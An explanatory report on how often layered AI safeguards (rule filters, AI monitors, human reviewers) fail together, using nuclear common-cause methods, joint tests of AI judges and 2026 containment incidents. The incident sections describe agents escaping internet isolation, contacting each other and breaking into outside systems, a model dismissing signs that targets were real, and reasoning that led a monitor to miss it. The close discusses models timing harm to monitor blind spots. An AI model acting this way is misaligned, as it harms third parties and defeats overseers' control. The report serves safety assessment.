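Across all 17,296 possible groups of three, voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, and 68% of the groups never failed. Much of this gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which had failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Voting gave no protection when two of the three programs had made the same mistake, and the worst group still failed 419 times.

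The study used a single specification and one attempt per configuration, so the exact counts would probably change in a repeat. It also cannot show whether the models failed together because the problem was difficult or because they shared training data. The models probably learned geometry from much the same text, and the specification has been public for forty years. The 1986 experiment is better evidence that difficulty alone can produce joint failures, although its students could consult the same textbooks.

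### Looking for hard demands

The same cases can be difficult for two barriers that share no components, so inspecting the architecture cannot rule out this problem. Even if an assessor traces every server, supplier and policy document and finds that the barriers have none in common, that does not justify multiplying their miss rates.

Before testing the barriers together, an assessor can still look for harmful commands that all of them are likely to miss. Unlike the search for coupling factors, which starts from the barriers, this search starts from the demands. The assessor lists the features that would make a harmful command hard for each barrier to catch. These might be assembly at run time for the filter, great length for the monitor, and a resemblance to routine maintenance for the reviewer. The joint test should include commands with a feature that appears on every list, and commands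 that combine one feature from each list.

The company can also make hard commands rarer. It could refuse scripts above a certain length, or require the agent to request deletions through a form that lists the records to be deleted. In the easy-and-hard example, halving the share of hard commands from 10% to 5% would cut the joint miss rate of three barriers from 5.5% to 2.8%. If the share stayed at 10%, making all three barriers perfect on easy commands would leave the joint miss rate at 5.5%. The shared-cause probability γ can account for hard commands, but setting it to their full 10% share would overstate the risk, because each barrier still stops some of them.

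Changing the form of a demand may also help. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a follow-up that slightly altered inputs on which Knight and Leveson's programs had failed. The chance that the program failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. By analogy, a monitor that sees both the original command and a rewritten one might catch a few more cases, but the company would have to measure the gain.

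Assessors can overlook that keeping the builders apart also stops them from warning each other about errors in the requirements. Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against such errors. If the company forbids the people who write the filter's rules from talking to those who train the monitor, neither team can warn the other about archived records that the policy omits.

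## Testing how often AI safeguards miss together

To learn how often its barriers miss the same command, the company has to run them all on the same commands and count those that every barrier misses. Confirming a joint miss rate as low as the company's 0.0001 takes tens of thousands of test cases.

### Running every barrier on the same cases

The testers run every barrier on every command in a set that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, including commands that an earlier barrier would have blocked in real use. If they tested the monitor only on commands that the filter let through, they would learn how often both miss but not how often the monitor misses overall, so they could not compare the joint miss rate with the product of the separate rates. They keep each barrier's result for each command so that they can count the joint misses.

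With 1,000 harmful commands, the company might get these results for its filter and monitor:

| | Monitor blocks | Monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Filter misses | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The filter misses 10% of harmful commands and the monitor misses 5%, so if they failed independently, both would miss about 5 of the same commands. They both miss 14, about what the gateway fault would produce. From the same table, the filter's conditional miss rate is 28% for commands the monitor misses, compared with 10% for all harmful commands.

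Another 1,000 commands would probably give a different count, so the testers should report an interval. An exact binomial interval contains the joint miss rates under which the observed count would not be surprising. For 14 joint misses in 1,000 commands, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.3%. The product of the individual miss rates, 0.5%, lies outside this interval, so the testers can reject independence. If they had found 7 joint misses, the interval would have been 0.3% to 1.4%, which includes both the 0.5% expected under independence and the gateway's 1.36%.

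The testers should send test commands along the same path that real commands take. If they feed them directly to the filter and the monitor, they bypass the gateway and can't see whether it cuts anything off. They also need to send harmless commands to count the false alarms that each added barrier causes.

### How many cases a small joint rate needs

If the true joint miss rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no joint miss in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Testers who see no joint miss in *n* cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

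A test of 1,000 harmful commands with no joint misses therefore supports an upper bound of 0.003 on the probability of a joint miss, which is 30 times the company's estimate of 0.0001. At 100 demands a year, that bound allows 0.3 harmful events a year. To support its estimate, the company needs to test about 30,000 harmful commands with no joint misses, or about 47,000 if one gets through all three barriers.

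The agent proposes only 100 harmful commands a year, so the company would have to write or generate nearly all of the test commands. The rule assumes that each command is drawn independently from those the agent would really propose. If the testers make 30,000 commands by rewording 300 originals, and the barriers treat each original and its variants alike, they have in effect tested 300 commands, and the bound is 1%. Even a large set of commands written from the safety policy would still leave out archived records.

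Adding more hard commands to the test gives the testers more joint misses to study, but they then have to weight each kind of command by its share of real use. Suppose 10% of real harmful commands are hard, and the barriers jointly miss 6% of the hard commands tested and none of 500 easy ones. The hard commands contribute 0.6% to the overall joint miss rate. By the rule of three, the miss rate for easy commands could be as high as 0.6%, which would add up to 0.54% after weighting. The easy commands can thus account for nearly half of the 1.14% upper estimate, even though the testers observed no misses among them.

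A person cannot carefully read 30,000 commands, but the testers can run them all through the filter and the monitor with little effort and give the reviewer only those that both miss. If the filter and the monitor miss independently, about 150 commands will reach the reviewer. If the reviewer refuses all 150, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% on the reviewer's miss rate for these commands. Multiplying this by the 0.5% of commands that reach the reviewer again gives 0.0001 for the rate at which all three barriers miss together. The testers should mix these commands into the reviewer's ordinary work, because a person who knows that every command is harmful will refuse them all.

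### Yang's test of rules and AI judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), Chenglin Yang ran a joint test on barriers much like the company's filter and monitor. The test set contained 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, of which 560 were labelled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". Yang counted misses on the 560 actions labelled "block".

Five barriers judged every action. One was a set of 174 rules, each searching the action's text for a pattern. The other four were AI judges, three of them Claude models from Anthropic and one recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions contained a word that revealed the answer.

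Two of the Claude judges each missed 59 harmful actions, or 10.5%. They missed 29 of the same actions, or 5.2%, whereas independent judges with that miss rate would both miss 1.1%. When either judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. The rules alone missed 13.4%. The rules and one of these judges both missed 7 actions, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The rules caught the actions that judge missed about as often as they caught the others.

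If the company's monitors behaved like the two judges, adding a second AI monitor would reduce risk much less than its miss rate suggests. If a second monitor that also misses 5% were independent of the first, it would cut the baseline of 0.01 harmful events a year to 0.0005. If it missed half of what the first one misses, it would cut the baseline only to 0.005.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

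Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent barriers that would give the same joint miss rate if each had the typical miss rate of the barriers tested. The typical rate *g* is the geometric mean, which for two barriers is the square root of the product of their miss rates. Then

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(*g*)

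The two Claude judges have a *g* of 0.105 and a joint miss rate of 0.052, which gives 1.32 layers, compared with 2 for two independent barriers. The company's filter and monitor, with a *g* of 0.071 and a joint miss rate of 0.0136, would give 1.62 layers.

The table gives the result for every pair made from the rules and the three Claude judges.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate | Equivalent layers |
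|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.21 |
| Rules and Haiku | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 |

The score reaches its floor when the barriers' misses overlap as much as possible. The floor is 1 only when the barriers have equal miss rates. If the company's monitor missed only commands that the filter also missed, the pair would still score 1.13. When one barrier is much weaker than the other, the floor can approach 2, and a score of 1.9 then gives almost no information about independence. Yang therefore reports the floor beside each score.

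Pairing judges from different vendors helped little. The GPT-5.5 judge scored slightly higher when paired with a Claude judge than the Claude judges did with each other, but the operator had not recorded how the GPT-5.5 judge's verdicts were collected. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, had complete records and scored between 1.26 and 1.43 with the other four, close to the range for judges from the same vendor.

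The test also showed that a barrier's miss rate can be a poor measure of how much it adds to the other barriers. Yang added cloud-computing rules to the rule layer. On a strict count, this cut the layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. All four judges had already caught nearly all the actions that the new rules caught. A much cruder list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions, caught a few that the judges had missed.

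### How far the result carries

The barriers could allow an action, warn, block it or send it to a human for review. The GPT-5.5 judge chose review for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. If review counts as a catch, that judge missed 1.4% and was the most accurate of the four. If review counts as a miss, it missed 9.8%. The choice of scoring reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred actions for review most often. Yang therefore reports both counts, and the table above treats review as a catch. The company should score a referral by what its reviewer then does, because a referral does not stop a harmful command that the reviewer approves.

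The rule layer's good results also depended on where the actions came from. It missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two collections from the project that produced the rules. Yang had helped to build them, and the project team had tuned the rules on one collection and patched them after seeing the other. On a third collection, from areas the rules did not cover, the rule layer missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 52.9%. In such areas, even if its misses were independent of the monitor's, it would still let through about half of the harmful actions the monitor missed.

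Yang then tried 558 risky commands that another research team had published. Every barrier missed most of them, and the misses of the rules and judges overlapped more than in the earlier collections, about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Yang therefore found the rules and judges to be nearly independent only in the first three collections, so the company would have to repeat the test on its own agent's commands.

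Even on those collections, the data do not prove independence. Seven joint misses in 560 give an interval of about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice what independence predicts. Yang set a standard in advance for calling two barriers independent, and the rule pairs did not meet it. In one collection, the rules had no joint misses with any judge in 129 harmful actions. By the rule of three, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 2.3%, and a pair with a true rate of 2% would show no joint misses in 129 cases about 7% of the time. The overlap between judges is much better established. The interval for the two Claude judges in the first comparison is 3.5% to 7.4%, far above the 1.1% that independence predicts.

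The test did not show why the judges' misses overlap. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other barriers missed it, then calculated how much of the overlap shared difficulty would explain. The answer ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on which other barriers the difficulty score included and how Yang counted reviews. That range is too wide for the company to tell whether rewriting hard commands into a simpler form would help more than replacing one of the judges.

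Yang also found that in 50 of 112 batches, one judge's responses came from a different version of Opus than the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was the field naming the model that responded. The switch affected 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another, so if unnoticed, it could look like a difference between the collections. The company should log the model field in every test and in deployment, or it may deploy a different monitor from the one it tested.

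### Correlated errors on other tasks

Yang's test is small, but other studies have found similar overlap between language models. These studies measured whether models make the same mistakes on exam questions, language tasks and forecasts. They are relevant to how much an assessor should expect two AI monitors to differ, but they did not test safety barriers and provide no miss rate for any monitor.

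Two of the studies are from 2025 and cover older models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models both answered a question wrongly in one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

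Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure adjusts for the agreement expected by chance between accurate models. When nine models judged the answers of others, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If these results hold for monitors, replacing models with more capable ones could lower each model's miss rate while raising the share of misses that the agent and the monitor have in common.

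Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine AI models from seven families that voted on whether one sentence follows from another, using the answers of 100 people as the standard. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

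Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

Here *k* is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges at the same average correlation cannot raise it above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli estimated that differences in item difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

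An assessor should use Yang's equivalent layers rather than effective votes, because equivalent layers come from the joint miss rate itself. Effective votes depend only on the correlation and describe how well a group's average or majority performs. For the company's filter and monitor, the correlation of 0.13 gives 1.77 effective votes, and the joint miss rate of 1.36% gives 1.62 equivalent layers. Using 1.77 in a risk calculation would understate the joint miss rate as about 0.9%.

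AI models also make similar errors when forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of events in 568 questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. The models may have seen some outcomes in training, but the correlation was 0.78 without the questions where this looked likely.

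In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of one small model bet against each other on the answers to factual questions. The ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies did no better than five. The correlation between models from different families was about 0.40, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model, so mixing families reduced the dependence between forecasters but did not eliminate it.

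Begin and colleagues also compared models before and after preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In one model, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after that stage. The agent and the monitor have normally both had this kind of training, so it might make them more alike. However, the experiments used short factual questions and mostly small models, and nobody has shown the same effect for monitors.

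These studies make it unreasonable to assume, without testing, that two language models err independently. They do not justify applying a figure such as 0.77 to safety monitors, because the models in Kohli's panel were wrong about a third of the time, and a monitor that misses 5% of harmful commands may share its misses with its partner to a different degree.

### Why average rates are too low against an adversary

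A joint miss rate is an average over a particular mix of cases, and an attacker can change the mix by repeating a command that gets past all the barriers. If one in a hundred harmful commands repeats a known joint miss, the company's joint miss rate is at least 1%, a hundred times its estimate, even though the barriers haven't changed.

Independence between barriers offers less protection against an adversary than against accidents. At a joint miss rate of 0.0001, a person trying commands at random would have a 63% chance of finding a joint miss within 10,000 tries. A person who learns from each refusal would probably need far fewer. An agent that rewords a command each time a barrier blocks it is searching in a similar way, even if nobody intends harm. Yang's test included no adversary, and Yang warns that a company facing one cannot treat a score near 2 as protection.

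Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did test safeguards against programs that adapt to them. They separate three questions that testers tend to confuse:

- Can an adversary achieve the same harmful goals against each safeguard, using a different request for each?
- Do the safeguards miss the same request?
- How often does an adversary succeed against the complete system?

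The formulas for the joint miss rate require data on how often the same request gets past every safeguard. Attacking each safeguard separately shows only how often each one misses, since a request that defeats one safeguard may fail against the next. Testing the same requests against each safeguard still doesn't establish how often they get through a working system, where the safeguards act in sequence and one that alters a request changes what the next one receives.

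Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the separate results for seven safeguards to estimate how much would get through the complete system, then compared the estimate with what did get through. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, the estimate was too low. The safeguard that was strongest against one adversary let through several times as much from another. Their models were several years old, so the rates do not apply to current systems, but both results are reasons to test the complete system against more than one kind of adversary.

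As a control, they also ran the same adversary twice against a model with no safeguards and measured how far the two sets of successes overlapped. The overlap was large, because some harmful requests succeed more easily than others. No pair of safeguards showed clearly more overlap than this. Without the control, a tester might blame the safeguards' design for overlap that comes from the requests.

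The company should report its average joint miss rate separately from its adversarial results. To get the adversarial results, it can give a team a fixed amount of time to defeat the complete system, then record how long the first success takes and whether the same attack works again. Limiting the number of attempts also makes a joint miss harder to find. If the joint miss rate is 0.0001 and the company suspends an account after three blocked commands, a person trying commands at random has about a 0.03% chance of finding a joint miss.

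### Human reviewers beside AI monitors

A human reviewer might make different mistakes from an AI monitor, but that benefit shrinks if the reviewer defers to the monitor's verdict. Psychologists call over-reliance on automated output "automation bias".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. A reviewer who can approve a command with one click but must justify a refusal in writing has a similar incentive to approve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that people are more likely to defer inappropriately to a system when they believe it knows more than they do.

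The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the outcome. The studies that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker bias, or none. The company's reviewers know the job, as the experts did, but someone who approves routine commands all day may have as little incentive to look closely as an online worker.

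None of these studies measured how often a human reviewer and an AI safety monitor miss the same harmful action, so the company has no published figure to use. Yang lists a human review layer among the things still to test.

AI judges can also defer to earlier checks. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false claim about an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even though the judge could inspect the evidence itself. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections, so telling the judge to ignore them may have a downside.

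Deference matters most for the commands that can cause harm. In the company's system, a harmful command runs only if the monitor has passed it, so a reviewer who can see the monitor's verdict sees a wrong one whenever the reviewer is the last protection. A test that mixes in commands the monitor caught will hide the problem. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves 1% of the harmful commands that the monitor flagged and 21% of those it passed. Because the monitor flags 95%, the reviewer's overall miss rate is still about 2%. But the joint miss rate for all three barriers is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.21, or about 0.001, and the company should expect 0.1 harmful events a year instead of 0.01.

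The company can test for deference of this size with only 100 harmful commands that the monitor passes. It disables the commands' effects and mixes them into the reviewers' normal work, showing the monitor's verdict for half of them and hiding it for the rest. If reviewers approve 2% when the verdict is hidden and 21% when they can see it, the company should find about one wrong approval among the 50 hidden-verdict commands and ten among the others, a difference too large to be due to chance. Smaller effects would take far more commands to detect, with about 1,100 in each group needed to reliably tell 4% from 2%.

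## Estimating shared failures from incidents and expert judgement

A joint test covers only the commands that testers think to include, and a rare shared cause may not show up in any test a company can afford. Assessors therefore also need evidence from real failures and, for causes that have not yet produced a failure, the judgement of people who understand the system. Nuclear analysts use both, and they estimate alpha factors from reports of past failures.

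### From an event report to an impact vector

Incident reports rarely describe clear-cut failures. For example, a crew might fill three backup pumps with the wrong lubricant. The first pump fails to start, the second starts but delivers too little water, and the third runs normally, though one of its bearings has begun to wear. Only one pump has clearly failed, but the same mistake could have stopped all three in a longer emergency.

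An analyst records this uncertainty in an impact vector, which lists the probabilities that the event would have disabled none of the components, exactly one, exactly two or all three. To fill it in, the analyst judges how close each component came to failure, for example 1 for the first pump, 0.5 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The rest is multiplication:

- Exactly one fails: 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
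- Exactly two fail: (1 × 0.5 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.50
- All three fail: 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

The impact vector is (0, 0.45, 0.50, 0.05), so the event adds 0.45 to the count of single failures, 0.50 to the count of double failures and 0.05 to the count of triple failures.

The analyst may also be uncertain about the cause. If the analyst is 60% sure that the lubricant explains all three problems, the vector gets a weight of 0.6. The other 0.4 goes to the possibility that the pumps had three unrelated faults. This adds 0.4 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 0.64, to the single failures. The event then contributes 0.91 single failures, 0.30 double failures and 0.03 triple failures. After coding every report this way, the analyst adds up each column and divides each sum by the total number of failures to get the alphas.

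These weights are judgements, and two analysts may reasonably choose different ones. *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 2007) gives the NRC a common procedure for collecting, classifying and coding the events.

Before using an event from a three-pump plant for a two-pump plant, an analyst must also adjust for the number of pumps. Suppose the event disabled exactly two of the three pumps. The smaller plant could correspond to any two of them. One of the three possible pairs contains both failed pumps, and the other two contain one each. The event therefore counts as one-third of a double failure and two-thirds of a single failure.

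Adjusting incident data from a small group of components to a larger one is harder, because the analyst has to guess how a component that did not exist would have fared. A flood that disabled both pumps in a room would almost certainly have disabled a third in the same room, but a crew that made the same mistake on two pumps might have noticed it before reaching the third. Some analysts distrust this upward adjustment, and an AI company with three barriers should be equally careful when using data from an incident at a firm that had two.

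### Updating the alphas with new events

A single plant has too few shared failures to estimate alphas from its own records, so analysts start from a general estimate and adjust it. They express the starting estimate as a Dirichlet distribution, whose weights behave like counts of earlier events. Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities using new evidence, then reduces to adding the new counts to the old weights.

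The three copies of the invented company's monitor have starting alphas of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03. If the company gives these alphas the weight of 20 events, the starting weights are 18, 1.4 and 0.6. It then records five new events.

| Copies disabled | Starting weight | Starting share | New events | Updated weight | Updated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 90% | 2 | 20 | 80% |
| Two | 1.4 | 7% | 1 | 2.4 | 9.6% |
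| Three | 0.6 | 3% | 2 | 2.6 | 10.4% |
| Total | 20 | 100% | 5 | 25 | 100% |

The share of events that disable all three copies rises from 3% to about 10%. If each copy still misses 5% of harmful commands and all three read every command, the joint miss rate rises from about 0.0044 to about 0.012. Events with fractional counts, such as the lubricant mistake, enter the table in the same way.

The choice of 20 as the total weight affects the result as much as the five events do. With the same starting shares, a total weight of 200 would give an updated share of 3.9%, and a total weight of 2 would give 29%. Even at 20, the 90% interval is roughly 3% to 22%. Nuclear analysts can defend a heavy starting weight because they have decades of data on similar pumps. The company has no comparable history for AI monitors, so it should use a light weight and show how the result changes with other weights.

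### The nuclear databases

Shared failures are so rare that most countries cannot learn enough about them from their own plants. Nine countries therefore pool their records in the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), which began in 1994 and now operates under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). NEA's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* describes it as the only international effort to collect and analyse large amounts of such data from different countries.

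Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, count 2,197 events in the ICDE database. The participating countries operate 202 reactor units, about 48% of the world's total. In 173 of the events, a shared cause disabled every redundant component. In another 267, it completely disabled at least two components but not all. In the remaining 80%, two or more components were impaired but at most one failed completely. An analyst who counted only complete failures would discard most of these events.

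The database also covers groups of similar components that had no shared events. For each group, it records the size, the test interval, the time under observation and the number of independent failures. The observation time totals 209,430 group-years (one group-year is one group observed for a year), which is needed to turn the 2,197 shared events into a frequency. A group has a shared event of some kind about once in 95 years, and one that disables every component about once in 1,200 years.

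For an AI assessor, the most relevant entries are those for digital control systems, which depend on software. They record only 10 events, but 5 of these disabled every component, and the observation period was just 59 group-years. That is a much higher rate than for pumps or valves. Ten events are too few to support a firm number, and Chatri and colleagues report that the members intend to focus on qualitative lessons from them. An assessor with a handful of AI incidents has even less reason to calculate alphas from them.

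The United States belongs to ICDE and also keeps its own database, which draws mainly on reports that plants file with the NRC and on reliability data from an industry institute. An earlier American collection, *A database of common-cause events for risk and reliability applications*, supplied statistics for analysts who followed the NRC's 1988 guide.

### Containment failures at OpenAI

Several AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached outside systems during security tests. The disclosures are detailed enough to show which barriers failed and, in most cases, what those barriers had in common.

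In July, agents that should have been isolated from the internet during an internal OpenAI test got online and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The technical report from OpenAI, which ran the test environment, describes two barriers that failed through the same component, an internal service that supplied software packages. One barrier was meant to keep agents off the internet, and the other was meant to stop them from communicating with each other. Many test runs used the same account for the service. According to METR (2026), an independent evaluator that investigated with Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other were in contact.

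Monitoring partly worked. On 27 June an alert led staff to the test, but they advised that it could continue. After another alert on 5 July, they took the package service offline and tightened the controls, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect the renewed activity until 19 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen agents communicating in late May, but that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand its significance.

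An analyst could code the incident for a group of three barriers: internet isolation, separation between agents, and the staff's response to alerts. Isolation and separation failed completely from one cause. The response failed for a different immediate reason, since staff saw the alert but misjudged it. On this reading, the analyst would record one double failure and one single failure.

But OpenAI says it designed its controls around its understanding of the threat at the time. If engineers shared the package service and staff let the test continue because both groups underestimated what the agents could do, one cause disabled all three barriers. An analyst who gives this reading a 30% weight would record 0.7 single, 0.7 double and 0.3 triple failures. The published facts are not enough to determine which reading is right.

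OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that protect its released products, to measure what the models could do without them. An analyst should not code these safeguards as failures, just as nuclear analysts treat a pump that is out for maintenance as unavailable rather than failed. Still, one decision removed several barriers at once, and an assessor of a test environment should start the event tree with only the barriers that are switched on.

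### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic and other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents, across six test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. All three happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on.

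Neither company knew that the test environment had an open connection. Anthropic writes that either side could have checked the connections before the tests, monitored the logs during them or reviewed the records more thoroughly afterwards. One mistaken belief, that the environment was sealed, may explain why the connection stayed open, why nobody looked for it and why the instructions were wrong. Those instructions may in turn have weakened the model's own restraint, which was another barrier, by encouraging the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

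Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers replayed the run of one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still attacked them, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

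The developer revised its account within a few months, and the revision changes how an analyst should code the event. On the first account, the misconfiguration and the mistaken instructions caused the model's restraint to fail, so correcting the setup would have restored it. On the later account, Mythos 5's restraint was weak for a separate reason and would probably have failed even in a correctly described environment.

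Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. One error in an agent's reasoning can therefore defeat both the agent's restraint and a monitor that reads that reasoning. The invented company should check whether the "recent activity" it shows its monitor includes the agent's explanations of its actions.

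Irregular's other clients had similar problems. During a test, one of Meta's models had internet access and broke into another company's systems. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026), blamed the access on a misconfiguration by Irregular. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also ran the environment in a separate OpenAI case, disclosed on 4 August.

The cases therefore share a contractor. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the disclosures after 30 July all concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. The scenario's fictional company had the same name as a real internet domain, and internet access was on by mistake. Irregular does not name the customers. Its explanation closely fits one of Anthropic's three incidents, but those incidents used different scenarios and shared the open connection and the contractor.

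The table also includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in this test.

| Case | Who ran the environment | What failed | What the failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI | Internet isolation, separation between agents, response to early alerts | One package service for isolation and separation; possibly one underestimate of the agents for all three |
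| Anthropic's incidents | Irregular | Internet isolation, checks by both companies, the models' restraint | A belief that the internet was off; the link to the models' restraint is disputed |
| Meta, and OpenAI's separate case | Irregular | Internet isolation | The contractor and, by its account, one scenario |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | AISI | The model's restraint | No misconfigured connection; the same model as in one Anthropic incident |

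The Hugging Face case and the Irregular cases had different causes, although they were close together in time and look alike in summary. OpenAI had closed the route to the internet and its agents got past the controls, whereas the route was open in Irregular's environments. Separate package services would have helped in the first case but not in the others.

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), dated 24 October, includes Anthropic's review of the AISI test, which found that Mythos 5 was very difficult to divert from its attack once it had started. Centrum.cz's *AI od OpenAI získala 147 tisíc řádků neveřejných dat a obešla zabezpečení*, a Czech news report, describes four further incidents from June that OpenAI disclosed on 15 October, all in internal training and testing. These later disclosures do not change what the earlier cases had in common.

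### What the incident records cannot supply

Before adding these cases to the alpha table, an assessor would have to decide how many events to count. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which brought its total to seven runs. These could count as seven events, four events, or one recurring misconfiguration. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, groups the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta together. If each event had disabled three barriers, and the starting weights were again 18, 1.4 and 0.6, the updated share of triple failures would be 28% for seven events, 19% for four and 8% for one. One event is the most defensible count because one cause produced the whole series.

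The number of demands is also missing. Six runs out of the 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed is about one in 23,500, and Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Neither figure is a miss rate, because a demand on the model's restraint arose only if the connection was open and the model came across a real system. If that happened in 600 of the runs, the miss rate would be 1%. Anthropic's first search also missed a set of runs with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident. A broader search of about 481 million records found no other incidents as severe.

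Published incidents overrepresent the worst failures. Suppose that, of 100 failure events, 90 disable one barrier, 7 disable two and 3 disable all three. If developers publish all the triple failures, one of the double failures and none of the single ones, three-quarters of the published events are triple failures, although the true share is 3%. Published incidents also make failures look rarer than they are, because most failures are never published. Both organisations that Anthropic managed to contact about its first three incidents had been unaware of the activity until then.

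Developers also choose what to investigate. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI set the review period as 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the May and June activity that OpenAI later described. Contractors write their own accounts too. Irregular stated that it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems, but a professor quoted by The Record objected that this could mislead, because the systems the models broke into belonged to third parties. ICDE deals with selective reporting by giving each country access to other countries' data only for the component types and years it has covered itself. It asks for complete records, even if they contain few failures.

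Even a complete record might not apply to the company's barriers. The developers' cases come from security tests in which the models were instructed to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards, whereas the company's agent maintains a database behind a filter, a monitor and a reviewer. The company can use the cases to decide which shared causes to look for, such as a common service or an unchecked assumption. To estimate frequencies, the company needs its own record of every barrier's result for every harmful command it discovers, including those that the first barrier blocked.

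### Asking experts about causes with no record

Some causes of shared failure have no record, and the most difficult of these is an AI model that conceals its aims. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* explains that a system trying to subvert human supervision might act harmfully only in the rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. Testers who sample its behaviour would almost never see it act harmfully. Because such a model times its harmful actions to coincide with the barriers' misses, the barriers' average miss rates are a poor guide to how often they would stop it.

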